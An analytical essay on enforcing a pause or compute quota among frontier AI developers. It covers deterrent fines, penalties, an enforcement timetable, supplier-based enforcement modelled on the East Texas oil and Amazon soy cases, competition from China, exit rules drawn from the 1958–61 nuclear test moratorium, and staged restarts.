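If a firm gains $2 billion from a breach and has a 40 percent chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $5 billion to make the breach unprofitable on average. If the firm also loses the gain when it is caught, its expected profit is (1 − p)G − pF, where G is the gain, p is the chance of detection and F is the fine. The fine then needs to exceed only (1 − p)G/p, or $3 billion. The table repeats both calculations for a $2 billion gain.

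| Chance of detection | Fine needed if the firm keeps the gain | Fine needed if it loses the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 40% | $5 billion | $3 billion |
| 10% | $20 billion | $18 billion |

For steel, a fine of 75 ECU a tonne could be enough to deter mills from exceeding their quotas. If a mill made a profit of 60 ECU on each extra tonne (an illustrative figure), the fine deterred a breach when the chance of detection was at least 80 percent. That chance was realistic because thousands of tonnes of steel are hard to hide.

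Wrongful fines weaken deterrence because they reduce the benefit of complying. If a compliant firm also has a 5 percent chance of being fined, the fine needed to deter a breach rises from $5 billion to $2 billion/(0.40 − 0.05), or about $5.7 billion. Delay also weakens deterrence. If the firm pays after three years and discounts the future at 10 percent a year, the original $5 billion rises to about $6.7 billion.

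Current AI laws provide for much smaller fines. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and the European Union's AI Act allows up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion, which is less than the $2 billion gain, so the fine wouldn't deter the breach even if detection were certain.

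A developer near a decisive lead may ignore a fine of any size. Suppose a secret training run raises its chance of winning a $1 trillion market by ten percentage points. The gain is worth $100 billion, so at a 40 percent chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $250 billion to outweigh it. Few developers could pay that, and a court can't collect more than a company owns. A developer that wins the market can pay out of its profits, and if it expects to go bankrupt without the lead, the fine takes money its owners would have lost anyway. A penalty has to remove the lead to have much effect on such a firm.

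### What the members could do to a developer

| Answer | When it takes effect | Effect on the lead | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction from the next quota | Next period | Shrinks it slowly | The developer may seek delays or leave |
| Forfeited deposit | Soon after the decision | None directly | It may be too small |
| Fine | Possibly after years in court | None directly | It comes late, and the developer may be unable to pay |
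| Stop on use of the model | At once | Removes most of it | Staff keep what they learned |
| Loss of chip supply | Over months | Slows further growth | The developer keeps the chips it has |
| Release of the others | At once, though catching up takes time | Lets the others close it | It may end the pause |

A deduction from the next quota suits small or accidental breaches. It should be larger than the excess, because the developer had the benefit early. If a developer with a quarterly quota of 20 units uses 23, a deduction of 1.5 units for each excess unit leaves it 15.5 units next quarter. Under a similar rule in the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, a country that exceeded its limit would lose 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for each excess tonne. Canada, which was far above its limit, announced in December 2011 that it would withdraw, and so never took the deduction.

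A deposit makes it more expensive to break or leave the agreement. Each developer would pay the money to a neutral holder at the start and lose it after a proven breach or an early exit. The holder would already have the money, so no one would need to collect a fine. A forfeited deposit should not go to the other developers, because they would then gain by accusing one another.

To remove the lead, the members need to stop the developer from using the model, both for customers and in its own research. An evaluator would have to check that internal use had stopped. The strongest measure is to require deletion, as the US FTC did in 2021 when it ordered Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete the face-recognition algorithms it had built with users' photos. But deletion doesn't remove what the staff learned. The UCSF scientists who destroyed their insulin clones in 1977 could repeat the work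 within months.

Cutting off a developer's chip supply depends on suppliers outside the agreement. The cutoff limits what the developer can do next year much more than what it can do this month.

In the basic compliance test, the threat is to release the other developers from the pause, which should be a last resort because of the harm it would do. A smaller penalty would let them match the breach, so that if one developer used 3 units too many, each of the others could use 3 more and the pause would otherwise continue. World Trade Organization rules similarly limit a country's authorised trade retaliation to the level of the harm. But where the main danger comes from the technology, every matching unit adds to it. If five developers each used 3 extra units, research would use 15 more units than the agreement allowed, five times the original breach.

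The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and water for generations usually began with small penalties and raised them for serious or repeated offences. This fits Levenstein and Suslow's findings on compensation and retaliation in cartels. A developer that reports its own mistake might lose only quota, while one that exceeds its quota repeatedly or by a large amount could also lose its deposit. A hidden training run should lead to a stop on the model from the first offence, because a small penalty would come too late.

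### From an alert to a penalty

The procedure has to finish while the other firms can still catch up. The following timetable is an example for an agreement that the law authorises and an independent office runs.

1. **Day 0, alert.** A meter, an evaluator or an employee reports a possible breach. The office tells the developer to preserve its records, but doesn't yet tell the other members which developer it is.
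2. **By day 3, first check.** The office looks for a faulty meter or an innocent explanation and compares a second source. If doubt remains, it can order the developer to suspend the job in question and save its state.
3. **By day 10, inquiry.** Inspectors read the job logs, visit the site and interview staff. Refusing them entry counts as a breach in itself, since a cheater could otherwise gain time by obstructing them.
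4. **By day 17, hearing.** The developer sees the evidence and answers it before a panel with no ties to any member.
5. **By day 21, decision.** The panel publishes its finding and the penalty. A deduction or a stop on the model begins at once, and the neutral holder keeps any forfeited money until the appeal ends.
6. **By day 49, appeal.** A different panel confirms or reverses the decision. If it reverses, the developer gets back its quota and its money with interest.

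If the office needs six weeks to notice a breach, the penalty comes nine weeks after the breach begins. In the earlier five-firm example with a shaky pause, the firms could tolerate a lag of just under four months, so nine weeks would be fast enough. It would be too slow if the cheater could gain a decisive lead within two months.

Whether to suspend the job on day 3 depends on how reliable the alert is. Let c be the loss to an innocent developer from pausing, and L the harm to the others if a guilty one continues. In the earlier example, an alert from one source had a 13 percent chance of being correct. Suspension is then worthwhile if 0.13L is greater than 0.87c, so L must be more than about 6.7 times c. If two sources raise alerts in the same month, the chance is 69 percent and L need only be about half of c. A saved job can resume within days, so c is fairly small.

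If a false alarm ends the agreement, it will most likely do so after the alert and before the decision. News of the alert may leak, and each of the other developers may fear that its rivals are about to restart. At the error rates in the earlier example, a pause among five compliant firms has a 30 percent chance of surviving the year if the others resume training at the first alarm, and about a 94 percent chance if they wait for an inspection to confirm it. Preparations to restart can also set off alarms, so the rules should state which are allowed.

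A wrongful decision could also drive an innocent developer out of the agreement, as a disputed assessment may yet drive Iraq out of OPEC. An appeal can correct most penalties, but it can't undo a decision to release the other developers from their obligations, because they will have trained new models before the appeal is decided. The panel should therefore release them only if two independent sources support the finding and the accused developer refuses to stop using its model. In a real emergency, the others would then have to wait a few weeks longer, a delay they could accept only if the original breach was discovered early.

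## Suppliers, buyers and firms outside the agreement

A panel can penalise a member but has no power over a developer that never joined. That developer still has to buy chips and sell its models. When a few companies handle most of an industry's goods, whoever controls that trade can enforce a limit on both members and outsiders without visiting every producer.

### Hot oil in East Texas

Drillers found the East Texas oil field in October 1930. Within a year thousands of wells were pumping from it, and crude that had sold for about a dollar a barrel sometimes fetched 15 cents or less. The Railroad Commission, which regulates oil in Texas, set production quotas, but many well owners ignored them. They pumped at night or laid hidden pipes, and local refineries bought the illegal "hot oil" at a discount. In August 1931 the governor sent the National Guard to close the field, but a federal court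 later ruled that he had exceeded his powers. By 1934 the field had more than ten thousand wells, too many for the state's inspectors to watch.

Most of the oil left Texas by pipeline, rail or ship, and shipments were easier to check than wells. In June 1933 Congress allowed the President to ban interstate shipments of oil produced above a state's quota. The Supreme Court struck down the power in January 1935 because Congress had given him no standard for using it. The next month Congress passed the Connally Hot Oil Act, which imposed the ban directly. Federal officials in East Texas could require a certificate showing that oil was legal before it left the state. They could have illegal oil confiscated, and a shipper who knowingly broke the law risked a $2,000 fine or six months in prison.

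The hot oil trade dwindled, and crude stayed at a dollar a barrel or slightly more for the rest of the decade. The price had already recovered to about that level in late 1933, so the Act probably helped maintain the price rather than raise it. Foreign oil could also have undermined the quotas, but Congress had taxed imported crude at 21 cents a barrel since 1932. Without that tax, refiners could have bought cheaper Venezuelan oil to replace much of what Texas held back.

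### How soy traders refused to buy

The Soy Moratorium relied on private buyers. After a Greenpeace campaign against soy from cleared rainforest, two trade associations announced in July 2006 that their members would stop buying such soy. Those members bought about 90 percent of the soy grown in the Amazon, so a farmer they refused had few other customers.

*Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) describes how a working group of traders, environmental organisations and government agencies mapped soy fields by satellite each year to find any on land cleared after July 2008 (originally July 2006). The group used a public register to identify the offending farms and put them on a list that traders had to consult before buying. Independent auditors reviewed the traders' supplier lists every year, according to *Brazil soy industry's exit from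 moratorium on using Amazon land could spur deforestation* (Associated Press, 2026).

Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues (2015) found in *Brazil's Soy Moratorium* that nearly 30 percent of soy expansion in the Amazon replaced forest in the two years before the moratorium. By 2014 the share was about 1 percent, even though farmers had planted another 1.3 million hectares. Compliance was fairly cheap. In *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*, Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026) estimate that farmers had already cleared 9.7 to 15 million hectares of Amazon land suitable for soy before the cut-off date. They also found no systematic difference between the prices farmers received inside and outside the moratorium's area. An AI developer would likewise find a limit on research easier to accept if it could earn money by serving customers with the same machines.

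The government was also acting against deforestation in those years, so the fall from 30 to 1 percent doesn't measure the moratorium's own effect. To estimate that effect, Heilmayr and colleagues compared deforestation before and after 2006, in the Amazon and the neighbouring Cerrado savanna, and on land that was and wasn't suitable for soy. The moratorium should have changed deforestation only on soy-suitable land in the Amazon after 2006. They estimate that it reduced deforestation there by 35 percent (plus or minus 16 points) in its first decade, saving about 18,000 square kilometres of forest.

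The threat of lost sales had no clear effect by itself. Where the working group did not monitor farms and farmers had not registered their land, the annual deforestation rate fell by only 0.16 percentage points, which could be chance. It fell by 1.53 points where the group monitored farms and farmers had registered their land.

The rule also covered only the part of a farm where soy grew. Gibbs and colleagues use this to explain why, in Mato Grosso, at least 627 soy farms cleared forest illegally during the moratorium but traders excluded only 115 farms for breaking it. Similarly, a chip supplier that cut off one data centre would leave a developer free to continue in another, so a refusal to supply should apply to the whole company.

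### Whether the clearing moved to the Cerrado

Farmers who could not clear Amazon forest could have cleared land in the Cerrado instead. Gibbs and colleagues found that from 2007 to 2013, between 11 and 23 percent of each year's soy expansion there replaced native vegetation, and the share was nearly 40 percent in the newest farming region. These figures show that the Cerrado lacked protection, but not that the moratorium drove farmers there.

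Mongabay's *Saving the Amazon has come at the cost of Cerrado deforestation* (2018) reported on a study that attributed deforestation in the Cerrado to displacement from the Amazon. Between 2003 and 2015, the deforestation rate fell from 7.8 to 2.5 percent in the Amazon state of Pará and rose from 0.36 to 0.8 percent in Tocantins, in the Cerrado. In percentage points, the rise was less than a tenth of the fall, and Amazon deforestation was already declining before the moratorium began.

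Heilmayr and colleagues found no unusual increase in clearing on soy land just across the border, but could not rule out effects further away. Moffette and Gibbs found in *Agricultural Displacement and Deforestation Leakage in the Brazilian Legal Amazon* that soy did spread into the less regulated region, mainly onto existing pasture. Production can therefore move to a less regulated region without all of the damage moving there too.

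*Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation in Brazil* (2022) gives the highest of these estimates. Villoria, Garrett and colleagues calculated that clearing elsewhere in Brazil offsets 43 to 50 percent of the deforestation avoided through traders' existing and proposed promises. Leakage to other countries was below 3 percent. The estimate covers more than the moratorium, but if the same percentage applies to the moratorium alone, the moratorium saved roughly half as much forest as the Amazon results suggest.

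An agreement's coverage also affects how well it works. Mongabay's *To be effective, zero deforestation pledges need a critical mass, study shows* (2022) reported that zero-deforestation pledges reduced deforestation by 57 percent in Amazon municipalities where more than half of the buyers had made them. In the Cerrado, company pledges covered less than half of soy exports.

### How the traders came to leave

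Farmers' groups objected that the moratorium was stricter than Brazilian law, which lets Amazon landowners clear 20 percent of their land. In August 2025 officials at CADE, the competition authority, opened a case against the two trade associations and about 30 companies over claims that the moratorium was a collective boycott. CADE ordered them to suspend the moratorium or be fined 250,000 reais a day. A federal court lifted the order within days, and in November a Supreme Court judge froze the whole case, according to the law firm Lefosse's *Soy Moratorium* (2026).

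A tax law in Mato Grosso, the largest soy-growing state, did more damage by withdrawing tax benefits from companies whose environmental agreements went beyond legal requirements. O Povo's *Exportadores de soja deixam acordo sobre desmatamento na Amazônia* (2026) reported that an injunction blocking the law lapsed on 31 December 2025. A farmers' leader told the Associated Press that the state estimated the benefits at about 4 billion reais ($743.5 million) a year.

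Within days ABIOVE, one of the two associations, announced its withdrawal. It said the moratorium had "fulfilled its historical role", according to Bloomberg's *Top Soy Traders Exit Pact That Protects Amazon Forests* (2026). The exporters' association ANEC was still in the moratorium at that point, but several of the largest traders belonged to both associations. Greenpeace called the withdrawal a business decision, since no law required companies to leave.

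On 12 August 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the moratorium and the state tax laws. ABIOVE welcomed the ruling but spoke of the moratorium in the past tense, as Sá Pessoa (2026) noted in *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium*. CADE dismissed its case in September without deciding whether the moratorium had broken competition law, and closed it permanently on 7 October. The moratorium is therefore lawful, but most of the traders have left it.

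Rausch and colleagues estimate that the end of the soy moratorium will cause 1.4 million (±0.67 million) hectares of extra deforestation over ten years. They also warn that the market could split, with careful buyers taking soy from old fields and other buyers taking the rest. *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia* (Garattoni, 2026) reports a similar warning from one of Rausch's co-authors, at WWF Brazil, that about 15 percent of output might go to the European Union free of deforestation while nobody checks the rest.

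Mato Grosso could make membership in the moratorium too expensive without banning it. A government that wanted faster AI development could do the same to chip makers or cloud companies through taxes, contracts or export licences. Foreign governments can oppose such measures. In June 2026 the US trade representative's office cited the Mato Grosso law in its case for a 25 percent tariff on Brazil.

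### Chip makers and cloud companies

The supply of AI chips is at least as concentrated as the Amazon soy trade. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers buy, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, including those that Google and Amazon design. A supplier could demand a certificate from the agreement's inspectors before delivering chips, much as federal officials did with East Texas oil. But many suppliers own part of a developer or compete with one. The ownership stakes below are from 2024 and 2025 and may have changed.

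| Company | What it could withhold | Ties to frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Chip manufacturing | No known large stake; makes chips for most of them |
| Nvidia | Chips | Has invested in OpenAI and xAI; agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic |
| AMD | Chips | Gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares |
| Google | Its own chips and cloud services | Is a frontier developer; reportedly owned about 14 percent of Anthropic |
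| Amazon | Its own chips and cloud services | Invested $8 billion in Anthropic; trains its own models |
| Microsoft | Cloud services | Owned about 27 percent of OpenAI; agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic; trains its own models |
| SpaceXAI | A data centre | Is a frontier developer; rents Colossus 1 to Anthropic |

A supplier that owns shares in a developer loses money by cutting it off, while one that competes with the developer gains. Google, which supplies Anthropic, is both a shareholder and a competitor. An independent office should therefore decide whether a developer has broken the agreement, and suppliers should act only on its findings. TSMC has the fewest conflicts of interest, but its chips take months to make, so its refusal to supply a developer would take effect slowly.

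Cloud companies could switch off a customer's machines the same day. But Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their capacity, while Google, Meta and SpaceXAI own most of theirs, so enforcement through cloud companies alone would bind Anthropic and OpenAI much more tightly than the other three.

If suppliers agreed among themselves to refuse a developer, they could be accused of a collective boycott, as the soy traders were. A government order would avoid that problem. The United States already requires licences to export advanced chips to some countries, but an American developer needs no such licence to buy them at home. Suppliers may also oppose limits that reduce their sales. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* noted in March 2025 that Anthropic's support for stricter export controls put it at odds with Nvidia and Microsoft.

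### Customers and insurers

Soy traders acted because their customers feared for their own reputations, and the traders could buy equally good beans from old fields. A bank that buys AI services has less reason to demand a pause, since it would like a better model. It might still want proof that the developer keeps its safety commitments, especially if the developer's agents will have access to the bank's systems. A government has more reason to consider the danger to everyone else. If it bought only from compliant developers, developers outside the agreement would have a reason to join, provided the government's contracts were worth more to them than the research they gave up. Some large customers, including Microsoft and Amazon, also compete with the developers.

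Insurers don't build rival models, though they may hold developers' shares as investments. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. An insurer could instead insure only businesses that use models from compliant developers. This could work for ordinary losses, such as leaked customer data, but it would do less to prevent a catastrophe too large for any insurer to cover, because the premium would not reflect the full loss.

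### How much outsiders could replace

Suppose, for illustration, that members of an agreement use 80 of every 100 units of R&D compute and cut their use by 40 percent. They give up 32 units, so the total falls by 32 percent. If outsiders replace a quarter of that cut, they add 8 units and the total falls by 24 percent. In general, the fall is

s × c × (1 − r),

where s is the members' share of the total, c is the proportion they cut, and r is the share of the cut that outsiders replace.

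| Share of the cut replaced | Members' use | Outsiders' use | Fall in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 20 | 32% |
| A quarter | 48 | 28 | 24% |
| Half | 48 | 36 | 16% |
| All | 48 | 52 | None |

Outsiders would have to use 2.6 times as much compute as before to replace the whole cut. Because chips are scarce, many of the extra machines would at first have to come from the members. A member might rent out capacity that it could no longer use for research, or give up its place in the queue for new chips. The agreement could forbid members to rent machines to outsiders for capability research, but only the chip makers can control who takes a member's place in the queue.

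The total doesn't show how close the outside firms are to the frontier. Eight extra units could soon put a close follower in the lead but would add little immediate danger at a company two years behind.

#### Chinese developers

The most recent estimate of China's lag is Amodei's, at six to twelve months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Such comparisons rely mainly on released models, so they can miss progress that either side keeps secret.

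#### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone can download and run it. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that these models lagged the state of the art by about three months on average, in a comparison that included American models such as Meta's Llama.

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published. A chip maker's refusal to sell chips can hinder the training of the next model, but it doesn't affect copies already in use. Members should also agree not to publish the weights of models near the limit, because doing so would immediately give outsiders much of the members' lead.

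#### New companies

A pause could encourage researchers to leave and start a company outside it. xAI released a model close to the frontier about two years after its founding, so new companies are a small threat to a pause of a few months but a serious one to a quota that lasts for years. A new company would need many chips, so members of the agreement could find it early if the chip suppliers were included.

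### The China objection

Amodei wrote in his November essay that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". If American developers stop and Chinese developers continue at the same pace, each month of the pause shortens the American lead by a month. American developers could lose the lead permanently if whoever is ahead when AI begins to improve itself stays ahead. If the new leader were also less careful, the pause would have increased the danger.

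#### Slowing China through export controls

Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills on chips. The MATCH Act would press allied countries to match American limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a say over exports of advanced chips, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are.

Chips are a plausible place to apply pressure. In Senate testimony, Feith (2026) said Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, said the most significant controllable factor in whether China catches up is access to advanced chips and the tools to make them.

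If export controls held Chinese developers to 80 percent of the American pace (an assumed figure), American developers could stop for about ten weeks a year without losing any of their lead. But Feith's figures compare single chips, and China can partly make up the difference by using more chips or smuggling in better ones. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

Some supporters of the controls have a commercial interest in them. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a race looking backwards US digital export controls* (2026) attributes the pressure in Congress to lobbying, and cites a Reuters report that the memory-chip maker Micron was a driving force behind the MATCH Act. Micron competes with Chinese memory makers, and Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers. Their commercial interest is a reason to check their claims carefully, but it doesn't show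 that the controls fail.

#### Keeping the pause short

By Amodei's estimate, a six-week pause would leave most of the lead intact. The lead may shrink by less than six weeks, because followers progress partly by copying the leader, as in Gan's diffusion model. Developers can also make copying harder. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from using its models, wherever they operate.

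Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that China expects to remain one to two years behind in models and hopes to win by putting AI into robots, drones and weapons sooner. If that is right, delaying frontier models by a few weeks would matter little to the outcome. But this is an interpretation of Chinese strategy, and China might change its plans if it saw American developers stop.

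#### A matched agreement

If China stopped too, and each country could verify that the other had, the objection would largely disappear. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could pass on warnings but would not limit what either country builds.

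The United States could offer to relax its export controls in return for Chinese restraint, but China may see a pause combined with continued controls as a way to keep it behind. China has more reason to accept a short pause, which holds back the leader, than a long quota based on present compute, which would preserve the American advantage. Japan accepted a smaller battleship quota than Britain and the United States in 1922, but in 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

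## Ending a pause

When Japan decided to leave the naval treaty in 1934, it had to give two years' notice, so the other navies had time to respond. The countries that stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 had no guarantee of notice, because they stopped without a treaty.

### The nuclear test moratorium

In March 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear testing if the other nuclear powers did too. The United States and Britain wanted to finish their planned tests first. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 30 September, according to sakharov.space's *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb*, a history of the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov.

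In 1958, President Eisenhower offered to stop American nuclear tests for one year from the start of talks on a permanent ban, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October. A week later, in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower complained that Soviet tests had continued. Those tests released him from his offer, but he kept to it, and the Soviet tests soon stopped.

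Eisenhower later extended the one-year moratorium to the end of 1959. By then the talks had stalled, partly over whether instruments could detect underground explosions. *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (Eisenhower, 1959) declared the United States "free to resume" testing from 1 January 1960. Eisenhower promised to announce any resumption in advance and said that laboratory work on weapons would continue. The Soviet government had promised in August not to test unless the Western powers did. The moratorium therefore came to depend on two separate promises, and the American one was only to give advance notice.

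France took no part in the talks. It exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960 and had tested four by the end of April 1961. Because France was a Western power, the Soviet Union could claim that its own promise no longer applied. Khrushchev complained about the French tests to the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India* (1961). But American intelligence thought he had stronger reasons to resume testing, namely that the Soviet military wanted to test new weapons and that he wanted to put pressure on the West over Berlin.

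On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev told his nuclear scientists that tests would soon resume. Sakharov handed him a note warning that resuming them would help the United States improve its weapons and damage the talks, and Khrushchev rebuked him at dinner. According to a record in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Khrushchev told John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, on 26 July that Soviet scientists wanted to test but the Americans might start first.

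The Soviet Union announced on the evening of 30 August, Washington time, that it would resume nuclear testing, and exploded the first bomb on 1 September. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, according to Time. Khrushchev had told Nehru that the largest bomb would be 20 megatons, but the one tested on 30 October yielded about 50 megatons, the largest human-made explosion ever.

Staff at the Nevada test site received orders on 1 September to prepare for testing, according to a report in the archive of ICAAD, a human rights organisation. The first American test, a small underground explosion, followed on 15 September. The United States did not begin a large series of atmospheric tests until April 1962. Kennedy had said in March that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for experiments that might never happen.

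#### What the Soviet Union prepared in secret

There is good evidence that the Soviet Union secretly prepared to resume testing. Besides the July meeting, there is the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), which judged that work at the test sites had been under way for many months. But the estimate described this work as contingent, so it doesn't prove that the Soviet Union had always intended to resume. In August, American officials were also discussing whether to announce tests of their own, according to the State Department's *August 1961*, a list of documents.

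The claim that the Soviet Union secretly tested during the moratorium is much weaker. The intelligence estimate mentioned secret tests only as a possibility. The list of Soviet tests that Russia published in 1996 has none between November 1958 and September 1961, though instruments at the time could have missed very small ones. The United States also came close to breaking the moratorium when scientists at Los Alamos carried out about 35 experiments in which fission released less energy than a pound of explosive.

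Preparing for tests broke neither side's promise. Giving only two days' notice didn't break a promise either, since only Eisenhower had promised any notice. The terms of a pause among AI developers should therefore require a notice period and specify which preparations are allowed. If some developers may assemble data and rehearse a large run, all should be free to do so, and each should declare it. Otherwise the developer that prepared in secret will gain the most from the restart.

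### Five ways to end a pause

| Exit rule | Who can hasten the end | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Nobody, unless a member leaves | Members that agree to an extension |
| Safety condition | Developers that produce the evidence | Whoever judges the evidence |
| Vote | A group with enough votes | A minority, if ending the pause takes a large majority |
| Automatic renewal | Anyone whose objection stops renewal | Nobody, if one objection is enough |
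| Release after a breach | A cheater, or an accuser whom the panel believes | The panel |

A fixed end date lets developers plan, but the pause then ends whether or not anyone has made AI safer. Members can also keep extending the pause, as the European Commission did with steel quotas it had meant to last eight months.

A pause that lasts until a safety condition is met avoids ending too early, but it may never end. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes that an international halt could end once humanity has "justified confidence" that developing advanced AI won't cause a catastrophe. Because people disagree so much about the danger, whoever decides whether that condition is met would have great power, unless the agreement also specified what evidence would be enough.

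The members of the International Whaling Commission kept the power to end their pause on commercial whaling. In 1982 they voted to set commercial catch limits at zero from 1986 and to review the decision by 1990. Raising the limits takes a three-quarters majority, which the whaling countries have never had. Japan left in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. AI developers voting on whether to end a pause would also be tempted to vote according to their commercial position. A developer with many new chips would gain more from a restart than one with few, even if both saw the same danger.

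The default renewal rule determines how easily members can end a pause. If a five-member pause renews every three months unless four members vote to end it, any two can keep it going, but if it renews only when nobody objects, any one can end it. Eisenhower's 1958 offer to suspend nuclear tests had stricter renewal terms. After the first year, he would have extended the suspension annually only if an inspection system was working and disarmament talks were making progress.

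He also showed that members can have the right to end a pause after a breach and choose not to use it. If the Soviet tests of November 1958 had automatically ended the American suspension, the moratorium would have lasted days instead of almost three years.

A pause among a few developers could combine these rules. It would be reviewed every quarter and would end once an independent judge found the safety condition met. Even without that finding, it would expire after a fixed period, such as two years, unless the members or a legislature renewed it. The expiry date would protect developers from a judge who always refuses to end the pause, but the pause might then expire before the safety condition is met. Regular reviews would be useful in any case, because the response window shrinks as compute grows.

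### What accumulates during a pause

Khrushchev told Nehru that countries had kept producing nuclear bombs during the three years without tests. A pause in AI training similarly leaves developers able to prepare for later training. Chip makers keep delivering hardware that developers ordered long before, and customers' use of existing models supplies data for training the next ones. Researchers can also try new methods in small experiments. Amodei acknowledged that such research would offset some of Anthropic's delay, though far from all of it, according to UA.News.

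If a developer's compute keeps doubling every six months during a one-year pause, it ends the pause with four times the hardware. A training run that would have taken four months then takes one, provided the work divides well among the extra chips. The run would have finished in month 4 without the pause and finishes in month 13 with it, so a 12-month pause delays the model by nine months. If small experiments during the pause also made the developer's algorithms three times as efficient, the run would take about ten days.

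At the same growth rate, the amount of hardware would grow about a thousandfold during a five-year pause, though shortages of chips or electricity would probably slow the growth. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project's Plan A includes such a pause from 2035 to 2040.

Extra hardware doesn't speed up all research equally. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, assumes that four times the compute only doubles the speed of research. If development at full speed takes 18 months, as in his model of three racing labs, then by his formula a one-year pause at the start delays the finish by only about five months.

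### Restarting in stages

A staged ceiling limits how much of the accumulated hardware developers may use for research at first. In the next table, a developer had one unit of R&D compute before its one-year pause. The ceiling starts at one unit when the developer restarts, doubles every three months, and ends after a year.

| Months after restart | Units available | Units allowed | Original four-month run at that ceiling | Same run with no ceiling |
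|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 months | 1 month |
| 3 | 5.7 | 2 | 2 months | 3 weeks |
| 6 | 8 | 4 | 1 month | 2 weeks |
| 9 | 11.3 | 8 | 2 weeks | 11 days |
| 12 | 16 | No limit | 1 week | 1 week |

The developer starts at its old speed, and each stage at most doubles its research compute. Inspectors can study the models from one stage before the next begins. The jump still happens, but the ceiling spreads it over a year.

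Over that year the developer may use only about 43 percent of the compute it could have put into research. It can sell some of the rest to customers or use it for safety work. But the members need another year of monitoring, and outsiders gain another year to catch up. Cheating is also easier than before the pause, because a developer already owns the machines for a much larger training run.

Gan's model includes a stricter version, in which a lab spends a year on safety research and then repeats its original development schedule. Because its compute has quadrupled, the lab needs only an eighth of it for capability research instead of half, and it puts the rest into safety. Its risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 percent if safety research is 69 percent as productive as in his main scenario. But customers get no service for more than two years and lose 13 percent of the value of five years'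 service. If safety research is as productive as in the main scenario, a version with 7.5 months of preparation reduces that loss to 4.1 percent.

If safety research is only half as productive as in the main scenario, no schedule can meet both his monthly risk limit and his one-year limit on delay. All these figures depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments about risk, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces risk.

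### Whether a pause lowers the risk

Supporters of a pause expect safety research to catch up with capabilities. In Gan's main scenario, a year of such research at the usual effort cuts the danger from every later model by about 64 percent. This assumes that lessons from today's models also apply to much stronger ones. If they don't, researchers may need to build the stronger models to learn how to control them, and a long pause would achieve less.

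The main argument against a pause is that developers will advance too fast once it ends. Researchers would then have less time to study each new model before the next one, and governments would have less time to respond. The AI Futures Project has warned that compute left unused under an international agreement could cause very rapid progress when the agreement ends. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists rapid progress after a pause among the ways a pause could backfire.

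Gan examines this worry by assuming that researchers learn nothing during the pause. The lab then spends an extra year exposed to the danger of its existing model, but after restarting it spends less time at each of the more dangerous levels. A one-year pause at the beginning lowers the risk of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that starts after about month 13 of the 18 raises the risk, because the lab is then waiting with a more dangerous model.

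This result is surprising because the faster restart makes an early pause safer. But Gan assumes that moving from one capability level to the next is equally dangerous at any speed, which critics of a pause dispute. If a quick succession of models gives people less chance to notice problems, speed itself adds danger, and a staged ceiling would remove part of it. The build-up of compute is therefore a better argument against an unrestricted restart than against a pause, provided the members can enforce the ceiling and keep enough of their lead over outsiders.

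### Evidence for a restart

Members should agree on the evidence they need before the pause begins, when they don't yet know who will benefit from a strict or lenient test. Before the first stage they could require:

- a repair of whatever caused the pause, which an outside team has tried and failed to defeat
- safety tests of the strongest existing models, with pass marks that the members set in advance
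- a forecast of the next model's capabilities, with reasons to expect that the safeguards will still work
- a confidential declaration of each developer's new chips, data and untested methods, so that inspectors can estimate the jump
- a trial in which inspectors correctly measure research compute under the first ceiling
- a drill in which staff stop a large run and cut off its access to other systems.

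Each later stage should also depend on what inspectors found in the previous one. If a model turned out much more capable than forecast, the ceiling would stay where it was until the inspectors understood why.

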